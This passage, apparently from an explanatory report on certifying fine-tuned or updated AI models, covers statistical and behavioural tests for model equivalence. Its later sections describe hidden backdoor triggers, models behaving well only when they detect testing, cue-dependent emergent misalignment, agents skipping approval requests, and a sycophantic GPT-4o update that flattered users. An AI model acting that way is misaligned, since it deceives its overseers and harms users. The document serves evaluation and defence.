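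The objection has less force for a bare language model. The "weather" is a random number generator, which a tester who runs the model can control. The tester can also do without it by adding each possible next token to the transcript in turn. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, examining every branch is feasible for one step, but two steps give ten billion branches, so in practice the method covers only a few very short stretches of text.

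In practice, a test can also detect differences that don't matter. A tester might give both models the same random seed and report every difference in their outputs. Two models with identical probabilities could fail this test merely because their software lists the tokens in a different order. The test should compare the models' probabilities, or their output frequencies over many seeds.

### Larsen and Skou's reply

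Larsen and Skou answered the objection by giving every branch a probability and assuming that none is below a known minimum. With enough copies, the tester can then be as confident as they like of having seen every branch. If a branch has probability p or more, the chance that n copies all miss it is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5%, 90 copies bring this below 1%. A state can have at most 20 such branches, and 149 copies bring the chance of missing at least one of them below 1%.

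This is enough to tell the approval pair apart. Suppose an agent in the working state refuses at least 10% of requests, and the modified agent enters the rigged state at least 5% of the times it starts.

1. Start the agent 90 times and save its state after each start.
2. Make 87 copies of each saved state and ask for approval in every copy.
3. Report a rigged state if all 87 copies of any saved state are approved.

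The modified agent goes undetected only if none of its 90 starts leads to the rigged state, and the probability of that is below 1%. The reference agent wrongly fails only if 87 requests in a row are approved after some start, and the probability of that is also below 1% (at most 90 × 0.9⁸⁷). The procedure takes 7,830 continuations for each agent. It relies on frequencies, whereas the GSOS theorem concerns only which logs are possible.

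The tests themselves can be very simple. Deng and Feng (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity as Testing Equivalence*, use three constructions. The test ω always succeeds. The test a·t tries the action a and then runs t, and fails if the system refuses a. The test ⟨t₁, t₂⟩ copies the system and succeeds if t₁ succeeds on one copy and t₂ on the other. The probability Pr(s, t) that t succeeds from state s is:

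- Pr(s, ω) = 1
- Pr(s, a·t) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · Pr(s′, t), summed over the states s′ that an a step can reach
- Pr(s, ⟨t₁, t₂⟩) = Pr(s, t₁) · Pr(s, t₂)

The last line multiplies the probabilities because the two copies continue independently. For systems with finitely many states, Deng and Feng prove that two states are probabilistically bisimilar exactly when they pass every such test with equal probability, so the tester needs neither lamps nor ∀. Van Breugel and colleagues had already proved this for systems with a continuum of states, using much more advanced mathematics. They describe the tests as traces with branch points.

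Copying is effective here because it lets the tester learn more than an average. Suppose a step can lead to several kinds of state, and a test succeeds with probability r₁ from the first kind, r₂ from the second, and so on. Ordinary runs measure only the average of these probabilities. If the tester makes m copies after the step and requires the test to succeed on all of them, the result is the average of r₁ᵐ, r₂ᵐ and so on. If the r's are all different, the averages for enough values of m determine how likely each kind of state is. Deng and Feng's proof constructs tests for which the nonzero r's all differ, and handles those that are zero separately.

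For language models, the weak point is the minimum probability. If it is one in a million, the tester needs about 4.6 million copies of each saved state to have a 99% chance of seeing a given branch. Excluding unlikely tokens does not solve this, because it sets a minimum for each token, not for whole actions. For example, if only one 20-token reply counts as a particular action and each of its tokens has probability 10%, the action has probability 10⁻²⁰. A certifier can instead choose a minimum and state in the certificate that rarer branches are not covered.

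### The fork test on the two coins

The early-coin and late-coin agents from the previous section both ask for approval in half of all runs, so ordinary runs can't separate them. The tester can do so easily by forking, which means starting an agent, saving it before it has to decide whether to ask, and continuing ten times from the saved state.

- The late-coin agent flips a new coin in every continuation. All ten ask with probability 1/1,024 and all ten skip with probability 1/1,024, so they agree with probability 1/512.
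- The early-coin agent flipped its coin before the tester saved it, so all ten continuations agree every time.

Two copies are enough to make the probabilities differ. In Deng and Feng's notation, the test start·⟨ask·ω, ask·ω⟩ succeeds with probability ½ × ½ = ¼ on the late-coin agent and ½ on the early-coin agent, where both copies ask whenever one does.

Ten copies are enough only because the coin is fair. If the late-coin agent asked 99% of the time, all ten continuations would agree in about 90% of tests, so agreement would be very weak evidence. The probability that every copy asks would fall below 1% only with 459 or more copies.

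The result also depends on where the tester forks. If the tester forks before the start, the early coin hasn't been flipped yet, and each agent's continuations all agree with probability 1/512. They always agree if the tester forks after the decision. A tester who doesn't know when an agent decides can fork at several points and look for the first one from which the continuations agree.

A snapshot can also save too little or too much. If the early-coin agent writes the result of its flip in a private note, a tester who replays only the visible transcript loses the note, so the agent may flip again in each continuation and look like a late-coin agent. If the snapshot includes the state of the random number generator, every continuation draws the same numbers, and a late-coin agent looks like an early-coin one. The tester therefore needs to restore everything the agent has stored but use fresh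 randomness each time. To check that the randomness is fresh, the tester can fork the agent just before it answers a question whose answer should vary, such as a request for a random number.

Agreement between forks does not show that an agent is safe. If both agents were saved just after the start, the early-coin agent would score better than the late-coin agent on Abichandani and colleagues' consistency measure, even though it is the one that could skip approval in all of a company's sessions.

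### When forking is impossible

A tester can fork only the state they can save and restore. If a provider keeps a model's reasoning on its own servers and uses it in later turns, an outside tester who resends the visible transcript does not restore the same state. The provider could solve this without revealing the reasoning, either by returning it in encrypted form and accepting it back or by offering a command to duplicate a session. The developer can usually fork the complete state, so on this point its own tests can support a stronger claim than an outside tester's.

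Actions in the outside world are harder to undo. Restoring the agent's virtual machine does not unsend an email to a customer or reverse a payment in a bank's records. If a tester forks an agent after it has contacted a person, then in the second continuation the person will remember the first, but the agent will not. Testers can avoid this problem by using simulated services that they can reset, but the evidence then covers only the agent's behaviour with those services.

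Forking may also fail unnoticed. If a router chose the session's model at random, the restored session may go to a different model. An outside service may have changed between the original run and the continuation, or the agent may detect that the clock has jumped. Before relying on forks, a tester can continue several saved runs once each and compare the results with uninterrupted runs. If the frequencies differ, saving and restoring has changed the behaviour.

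A tester who cannot fork a run can still repeat whole runs, send commands partway through, and record refusals. In a system with known probabilities, the tester can then compare how often each sequence of actions and refusals occurs. These tests may not show when an agent settles a later choice, as with the two coins. In that case, the tester should certify equal frequencies of runs and refusals, within a margin, rather than bisimilarity.

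## Deciding how many tests are enough

A certifier who knows what the tests must observe still has to decide what result counts as a pass and how many tests to run. Equal total scores are a poor criterion, because models with the same score often fail different items.

### Equal scores and changed answers

The clearest evidence comes from quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and is meant to preserve its behaviour. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six quantization methods on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, which they call "flips". Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips by another 20–40% on multiple-choice tests.

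It seems odd that the gains and losses nearly cancel, since a four-option question has three ways to be wrong and only one to be right. The explanation is that models are less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 13B, 6.0% of the right answers and 14.6% of the wrong answers on the MMLU benchmark changed. Suppose a model with these rates originally gets 500 of 1,000 four-option questions right:

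- 30 right answers become wrong.
- 73 wrong answers change. If each moves to one of the other three options at random, about 24 become right.

The score falls by only six questions, although 103 answers have changed.

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, found the same pattern in two recent decision models, which pick one option from a fixed list (for example, whether an agent should call a tool). A 4-bit version of the larger model changed 1,000 of 31,275 decisions, or 3.2%. Of these, 436 got worse, 430 got better and 134 went from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points. On tests of social bias, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that 13–21% of responses changed on some benchmarks even where the total score did not change significantly.

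These studies cover compression, not fine-tuning. But there is little reason to expect fine-tuning to change fewer answers, because someone who fine-tunes a model, unlike someone who quantizes it, isn't trying to keep every answer the same.

To claim that the modified model is no worse, the certifier needs the number of questions that the reference model got right and the modified model got wrong, which is 436. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses a suitable measure, the negative flip rate, which is the share of items the old model got right that the new one gets wrong. The reference decision model got about 26,200 questions right (83.7%), so the negative flip rate here is about 1.7%. In a safety suite, a negative flip might be a request that the reference model refused and the modified model answers.

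The choice of questions also affects the count. In the same comparison, 89% of the changed decisions came from the 18% of questions on which the reference model gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7. A suite of clear-cut cases would have shown very few changes.

### Two-sample tests

Counting flips requires questions with right and wrong answers. For free text, a tester can instead sample outputs from both models and test whether they plausibly came from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) develops such a two-sample test for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises.

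Let k(y, z) be the number of positions at which two outputs y and z have the same token. For each prompt, the distance between the models is

E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average, y and y′ are independent outputs of the reference model, and z and z′ are independent outputs of the modified model. The distance is large when each model's outputs resemble one another more than they resemble the other model's. Suppose every reply is a single word, and the reference model refuses 90% of the time and the modified model 70%. Two replies from the reference model agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from the modified model with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 1.32 = 0.08.

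To find out whether an observed distance could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues draw both samples from the reference model, calculate the distance between them, and repeat this 1,000 times. They count the two models as different if the observed distance is larger than 95% of those 1,000 distances. A tester who can't draw that many extra samples can instead pool the two models' outputs and randomly reassign them to two groups.

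With 25 prompts and an average of ten outputs per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were fragments of Wikipedia articles. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models.

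Because k compares one position at a time, the distance depends only on how often each token appears at each position. The test therefore misses changes in which tokens occur together, and these matter for agents. Suppose the reference agent outputs "ask, delete" half the time and "skip, read" half the time, while the modified agent outputs "ask, read" half the time and "skip, delete" half the time. Each word is equally common at each position for both agents, so the distance is exactly zero, even though the modified agent never asks before it deletes.

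Later work shows how much detection depends on the method. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that Gao and colleagues' test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the one-letter prompt "x" and use the probabilities that many services report for the first token of the reply. They measured performance by the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, where guessing would give 0.5. Their method reached 0.915 on a collection of small changes, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. All the methods detected changes less reliably when they were made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. In one model, LoRA moved the weights about 250 to 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same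 number of steps.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It finds prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, and sets the temperature to zero so that the model outputs the more likely one. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method scored 0.9, while the next-best method that uses only output text scored 0.61 at the same cost. On models fine-tuned for one step, the new method scored 0.87.

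Such detectors are almost too sensitive for certification. They test the hypothesis that nothing has changed, which is already known to be false for a fine-tuned model. A broken tie on the letter "x" is also no reason to think that the modified model is less safe.

### Comparing the reference model with itself

Before attributing a difference to the modification, the tester has to know how much the reference model's results vary between runs. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, random sampling alone means that two attempts will differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A tester who runs each such prompt once on each model could therefore report that 18% of results had changed even though the models were identical.

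Rounding can depend on which other requests the server is handling, so it adds some noise even at temperature zero. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reproduced this noise by mixing their prompts with random traffic, then compared each original model with itself 1,000 times.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured the noise from restarting a server with identical settings. They started a 4-bit version of the larger decision model three times and compared the runs on 2,400 decisions. Two pairs of runs each differed on 22 decisions and the third pair on only four, so a tester who restarted once could have underestimated the noise by a factor of five. Quantization itself changed 136 decisions in that software.

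Noise also has to be measured in the same setup as the comparison. An 8-bit version, running in different software, changed 25 decisions. Restart noise is a poor explanation for these changes, even though 25 is close to the earlier noise figure of 22, because the 8-bit version's software gave identical answers on all 2,400 decisions after a restart.

The tester also cannot simply subtract the noise, because the effects of changing the model and changing the software can partly cancel out. For the smaller model, another 8-bit version differed from the original on 51 decisions when both ran in the same software, but on only 47 when the original ran in different software. The cleanest comparison is to run both models on the same software and hardware, restarting each several times.

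### Testing for equivalence within a margin

A tester who finds no statistically significant difference between the models can't conclude that they are equivalent. Suppose the reference model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the modified model with 8%, and the tester tries 200 requests on each. A standard test at the 5% level will miss the difference about three times in four. The fewer requests a developer tries, the more likely the modified model is to pass. But with 200,000 requests each, the test will usually detect a difference between rates of 5.0% and 5.2%, even though a reviewer might consider that difference harmless.

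An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The certifier chooses a margin, which is the largest difference the certificate will accept as equivalent, and assumes that the modified model is worse by at least that much until the data show otherwise. For a margin of 2 percentage points on harmful compliance:

1. Run n independent requests on each model and let d be the modified model's compliance rate minus the reference model's.
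2. Calculate the standard error of d, which is √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n), where p and q are the two observed rates.
3. Accept the modified model if d plus 1.645 standard errors is below 0.02.

If the true difference is 2 points or more, the modified model passes at most about 5% of the time. Suppose the models comply with 100 and 110 of 2,000 requests. Then d is 0.5 points, the standard error is 0.71 points, and the upper limit is 1.7 points, so the modified model passes. If they comply with 10 and 11 of 200 requests instead, the rates are unchanged but the upper limit is 4.2 points, so the modified model fails. The difference is not statistically significant in either case.

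The certifier can use the same formula to plan the number of tests. If both models really comply with 5% of requests, about 2,000 requests on each give the modified model a 90% chance of passing. Halving the margin multiplies this number by four, so a margin of 0.1 points would take about 800,000.

A certificate usually covers several findings, each with its own margin. If the modified model must pass every test, the individual tests don't have to be stricter, because a model with even one unacceptable difference still passes at most 5% of the time. But a good model becomes more likely to fail by chance. With 20 independent tests and a 90% chance of passing each, a good model passes all of them only 12% of the time. Raising that figure to 90% takes about 4,200 requests on each model per finding.

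This margin is one-way because only an increase in the modified model's compliance is a concern. For a two-way claim, the tester also checks that the difference isn't too large in the other direction. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) applied a two-way margin of 1 percentage point to the accuracy of image classifiers after 8-bit conversion. The versions that passed still changed 2.4–4.1% of their decisions. The 4-bit decision model would also pass, because the 95% interval for its change in accuracy is −0.20 to +0.16 points.

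If the certifier instead set a 1% margin on the share of decisions that got worse, that model would fail, because 436 out of 31,275 is 1.4%. The choice of what to measure can therefore matter more than the size of the margin. Both have to come from the safety review, not from statistics, and the certifier should choose them before seeing the results.

### No differences in 1,000 prompts

Sometimes the tester finds no differences at all. Suppose the models differ in some specified way, such as one obeying a stop command and the other ignoring it, on a fraction p of prompts. The probability of seeing no difference in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% for n = 1,000 gives

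p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true rate of differences were 0.3% or more, a test of 1,000 prompts would have at most a 5% chance of finding none. Finding none therefore bounds the rate at 0.3% with 95% confidence. For n prompts with no differences, the bound is approximately 3/n. Blagojevich and Sunderland give 0.15% for no changes in 2,400 decisions, slightly more than 3/n, because they use a two-sided interval. A single difference in 1,000 prompts raises the bound to about 0.47%.

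At a million conversations a day, even a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 differences every day. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

The prompts must also be independent. If the 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 50 originals, and all rewordings of an original give the same result, there are effectively only 50 tests and the bound is 5.8%. Reusing the prompts after fixing a failure they revealed doesn't give a valid bound either, because the developer has adjusted the model to them.

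Above all, the bound applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the prompts. Suppose that requests to delete data make up 1% of the test prompts but 20% of real use, and that the models differ only on those requests. If the models differ on 0.3% of all test prompts, they differ on 30% of deletion requests, and therefore on 6% of all real requests. Testing more prompts from the same distribution would lower the bound, but the models would still differ 20 times as often in real use as in testing.

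### Srivastava's bounds for rare triggers

A hidden trigger is a rare input condition under which the modified model behaves differently from the reference model. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses a trigger that appears in a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of inputs in real use. These fractions can differ without anyone intending it. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car's tests included very little snow, but its owner lives in a snowy region.

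The first result is that, if the test inputs are independent random draws, it takes 1/ε tests on average to find the trigger. To keep the probability of missing it to at most η, ln(1/η)/ε tests are enough. This is the zero-failure calculation, solved for the number of tests instead of the failure rate.

| Trigger frequency in tests (ε) | Tests for a 95% chance of hitting it | Tests for a 99% chance |
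|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 461 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,996 | 4,606 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,958 | 46,052 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The formula assumes that a test containing the trigger always reveals the difference. If the modified model misbehaves on only half of those tests, or the grader detects only half of the misbehaviour, the tester needs twice as many tests.

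Srivastava's second result concerns estimating the risk in real use. Consider two possible models, one safe and one with a trigger. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk from m random tests, the average error for at least one of these models is no less than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is the difference in average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in 20% of real use, and always leads to the worst outcome, so L = 1. With 1,000 tests, the minimum error is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 4.5 percentage points.

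With probability 0.905, none of the 1,000 tests contains the trigger, and both models produce the same results. The tester then can't tell whether the true risk is 0 or 20%, and the best guess is 10%, which is wrong by 10 points in either case. This gives an average error of about 9 points, twice the minimum given by Srivastava's general formula. With 50,000 tests, that minimum falls to about 0.03 points.

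The proof assumes that the two models behave identically on every input without the trigger and completely differently on every input with it. The tester sees only outputs and knows nothing about real use beyond what the tests show. Srivastava stresses that these are worst cases and that the results do not imply ordinary training produces such models. Fine-tuning often changes behaviour on other kinds of input too. Gao and colleagues found that training on code changed how a model continued Wikipedia articles.

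Srivastava shows that choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't help if the trigger inputs are scattered at random, because m tests then hit one with probability at most mε, however the tester picks them. With the numbers above, that bound is 10%. But such a trigger would, on average, be just as rare in real use.

Srivastava uses cryptography to make a trigger that is common in use but practically impossible to find. The model checks for inputs that only someone with a secret key can produce, and the tester has neither the key nor any way to run the check separately. The argument also depends on the standard but unproven assumption that suitable one-way functions exist. Srivastava proposes examining the model's internal activity to get around these limits on testing.

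### The alignment-verifiability theorem

A model might also behave well because it can tell that somebody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a theorem about such models. It makes three assumptions:

1. The tester observes behaviour on only a finite set of interaction histories.
2. The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested.
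3. Two of the possible models behave identically on all the tested histories and differently on some others.

So no behavioural test limited to those histories can tell these two models apart. If the models assign the same probabilities to every action in every tested history, they also assign the same probabilities to every possible set of test results.

The third assumption already contains almost all of the conclusion, and the argument would work even for models that cannot recognise a test. The argument is mainly useful for distinguishing two ways of adding tests. Repeating the same histories a million times gives more precise frequencies but cannot tell the two models apart, while testing new histories can if the models differ on at least one of them.

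The signal matters because it can keep the tests from including the histories that would reveal a difference. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. One hypothetical agent takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut through the lava. It would pass all 1,000 tests, but the resulting bound of 0.3% would be correct only for layouts with guardrails.

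Santos-Grueiro also derives a more encouraging bound. If a model cannot distinguish tests from real use, it cannot behave differently in the two on average. More precisely, the difference V between the probabilities of any action in testing and in use satisfies

V ≤ √(2I)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much the model can learn from everything it observes about whether it is in a test. Suppose tests and real use are equally likely, and the model's only clue is right 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.020 and V is at most 0.20. A model that takes some action only when the clue points to real use reaches this limit, because it takes the action in 40% of tests and 60% of real cases. Making the tests more realistic lowers the limit, but the certifier needs some evidence of how realistic they are to the model, which may notice things that people overlook.

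### Complete test suites for finite machines

For some systems, passing a finite number of tests proves equivalence. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied machines with finitely many states that respond to each input with an output. Tsun Chow turned this line of work into a practical method in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (1978). The method requires that both machines are deterministic and accept every input in every state, that the tester can reset them, and that the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states in the modified machine.

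Take an agent with two states, running and halted, and two inputs:

- running: "continue" gives the output "works" and leaves it running; "stop" gives "halts" and leads to halted.
- halted: both inputs give "nothing" and leave it halted.

The input "continue" tells the states apart, because it gives "works" in one and "nothing" in the other. If the modified agent also has at most two states, three tests are enough, each beginning with a reset:

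1. continue, continue (expected outputs: works, works)
2. stop, continue, continue (halts, nothing, nothing)
3. stop, stop, continue (halts, nothing, nothing)

If the modified agent passes, its starting state responds to "continue" with "works", and the state it reaches after "stop" responds to "continue" with "nothing". These are two different states, and the agent has at most two, so it has no others. The last "continue" in each test shows which state the previous input led to. Together, the tests show the output and next state for every step. The agents are therefore trace equivalent if we label each step with its input and output. Since they are deterministic, they are also bisimilar, so purely behavioural tests establish the strictest relation here.

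If the modified agent may have up to k extra states, Chow's method inserts every possible sequence of k inputs before the final "continue", which gives 3 × 2ᵏ tests in this example. That is 6 tests for one extra state, 3,072 for ten and about 3.1 million for twenty. The longer tests can be necessary, because an agent that ignores stop commands after it has continued 20 times needs 20 extra states to count that far, and it passes the entire suite designed for 19 extra states.

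No finite test suite is enough if the number of states has no limit. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine gives the same results in that experiment but behaves differently in another experiment. His result justifies Santos-Grueiro's third assumption whenever the possible models include machines of every size.

The number of states in a language model is limited in principle, because the model can read only a certain amount of text, but the limit is far too large to use. Each of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible transcripts of 100 tokens may be a separate state with its own probabilities for what comes next. Each extra state also multiplies the number of tests by the number of possible inputs, which is 100,000 instead of 2 if the inputs are single tokens. Random outputs are another problem, because the method relies on seeing each response only once. A certifier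 could assume that the model behaves like a machine with ten states, but passing the tests would not show that the assumption is true.

The method is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. A program that handles stop commands and approval requests may have a dozen states and a handful of inputs, and testers can use its source code to justify a limit on the number of states. A complete test suite can then establish that an update has not changed how the program handles a stop command, but it cannot establish how the model behaves before the command arrives.

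## Searching for changes that a standard suite misses after fine-tuning

The bounds on rare triggers hold only for prompts like the ones the tester drew. Fine-tuning can change behaviour on other kinds of prompts, so a certifier must also search for differences there. A suite can miss a difference in three ways, and each has its own remedy, so it helps to know which is likely. The suite may have no input that brings the difference out, in which case it needs new inputs. It may have the right inputs but score the responses badly or score the wrong thing, in which case it needs better measurement. Or the difference may be one of branching, which shows only when somebody forks a run or sends a command that nobody had sent before, and detecting it takes more powerful tests.

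### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges. In each one, the user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the hole. The fine-tuned model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts. On eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", a grading model rated about 20% of its answers misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o.

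Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggest that the second dataset was harmless because its answers make sense without assuming bad intentions.

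Some standard tests would have missed the change. The fine-tuned model complied with only about 4% of the requests in StrongREJECT, a common collection of harmful requests, so it would have looked safe to a developer who tested only refusals and programming. A developer who also ran TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, would have had a warning, because accuracy on it fell to 47.4%. The other tests missed the difference because they didn't include the inputs that reveal it. Branching can't be the cause, since a bare model's visible transcript is its complete state.

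The effect also varies considerably. *Emergent Misalignment* used one main recipe, but *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, fine-tuning on insecure code causes the effect only in the variants specialised for programming. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open-weight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and finds that models with the same overall misalignment rate can differ in which behaviours have changed, so matching rates, like matching accuracy scores, don't show that two models behave the same way.

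The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on which model does the grading and where the grader sets the threshold, and a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. The rate also depends on which answers are counted. After training on risky financial advice, a model will probably give a bad answer to "How do I make a quick buck?" Researchers studying how misalignment spreads have good reason to exclude such answers, since they only show the trained behaviour on the subject of the training, but a certifier should keep them because users would still get the bad advice.

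### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three remedies that seem to remove emergent misalignment: mixing the harmful examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks requested. The treated models did well on the usual eight questions, with misalignment at or near zero in most cases. The researchers then altered the questions to resemble the training data.

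| Fine-tuning data | Model | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, of which 20% are poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | "Bored on a fishing trip" instead of "a road trip" | 0% | 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Format the answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
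| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | A note that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, and the model with 10,000 helpful chats showed no meaningful drop on it. So these models passed the test that *Emergent Misalignment* introduced as well as TruthfulQA, which would have exposed that paper's original misaligned model. The last row shows that even a control dataset from that study was not as harmless as it had looked.

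A tester who uses the right cue can still miss the misalignment. If 0.41% of answers with the Python cue are misaligned, a tester who draws 100 of them will see no misaligned answer about two times in three. Dubiński and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of the eight questions from each model, and most of the misalignment appeared on two of the questions. Averaged over the questions, misalignment with the cue rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so less harmful data does not always mean less misalignment.

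Inoculation prompting produced stranger cues. One dataset had 90 questions and answers that fit Hitler's biography without naming him, all in the same odd format, plus 3,000 harmless examples. A model fine-tuned on this data answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked for its name in that format. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten new models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that answer in at most 1% of replies when the instruction was absent. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%, and it was also substantial after the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

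The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 90% in some of these models and left it at 0% in others, although the models differed only in their random training seed. A certificate should therefore cover one set of weights, not a training recipe, even if the developer has tested several models made with that recipe.

These experiments are small and artificial, and the remedies did help. For example, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers under the original instruction after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. But a company that accidentally lets some bad examples into its data will nearly always have diluted them with good ones, and this dilution hid the problem here. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still showed misalignment with the Python cue.

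All of these differences appear on untested inputs, and somebody who had read the training data could have guessed most of the cues. A deliberately planted cue can be harder to find. Betley and colleagues built a model that gave misaligned answers about half the time when a chosen marker was in the prompt, and less than 0.1% of the time otherwise. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant some differences that no efficient tester can find. A search can support a claim about accidental changes, but an evaluator also needs evidence about who trained the model and how before making a claim about sabotage.

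### Weaker refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data contains nothing harmful. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed this with Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. After training on either, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to more than 30% of a set of harmful requests, up from about 5%. Training Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model on Alpaca raised its rate from under 1% to about 16%. One explanation the paper offers is that the model partly forgets its earlier safety training.

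He, Xia and Henderson followed this up in *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) by asking which harmless examples make a model less safe. They picked 100 examples whose effect on the model most resembled that of harmful ones. A Llama 2 model trained on these complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists, bullet points or mathematics problems, so a person checking the data for dangerous content would have approved them.

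These models are old, and their rates don't predict how a model from 2026 will behave. The results still justify testing refusals after every fine-tune, even when the training data is harmless. A developer who skips those tests misses the difference because the remaining tests lack the inputs that would reveal it. Rerunning the reference model's refusal suite supplies those inputs and takes little work.

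Tests for emergent misalignment can't replace tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions. But most of those questions don't ask for help with anything dangerous, so the result doesn't show whether the models had become more willing to give such help. By contrast, the insecure-code model still mostly refused harmful requests but gave bad answers to innocent questions.

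### Updates that passed their tests and failed in use

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but approving each one separately would not have shown that the combined update was acceptable.

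OpenAI's offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small user trial suggested that people liked the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

This was mainly poor measurement. The trial used real conversations, so it included the relevant inputs, but asking whether people like a model is a bad way to find out whether it flatters them. A larger trial would only have given a more precise measure of how much people liked it. Untested inputs may also have contributed. In its first statement, copied in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI partly blames a focus on short-term feedback that didn't fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

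Anthropic's two accounts concern the software around a model, not fine-tuning. They matter to anyone certifying a whole agent, because users noticed a change in behaviour although the weights had stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults:

- A router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.
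- A configuration error sometimes made very unlikely tokens likely, so that a reply in English might contain a Thai word.
- A compiler fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. It occurred only for some batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together), so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

The router was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, later messages were likely to go there too. This is a difference in branching, like the early-coin agent's. A tester who sent single requests could measure the average damage but not how much of it affected the same people repeatedly.

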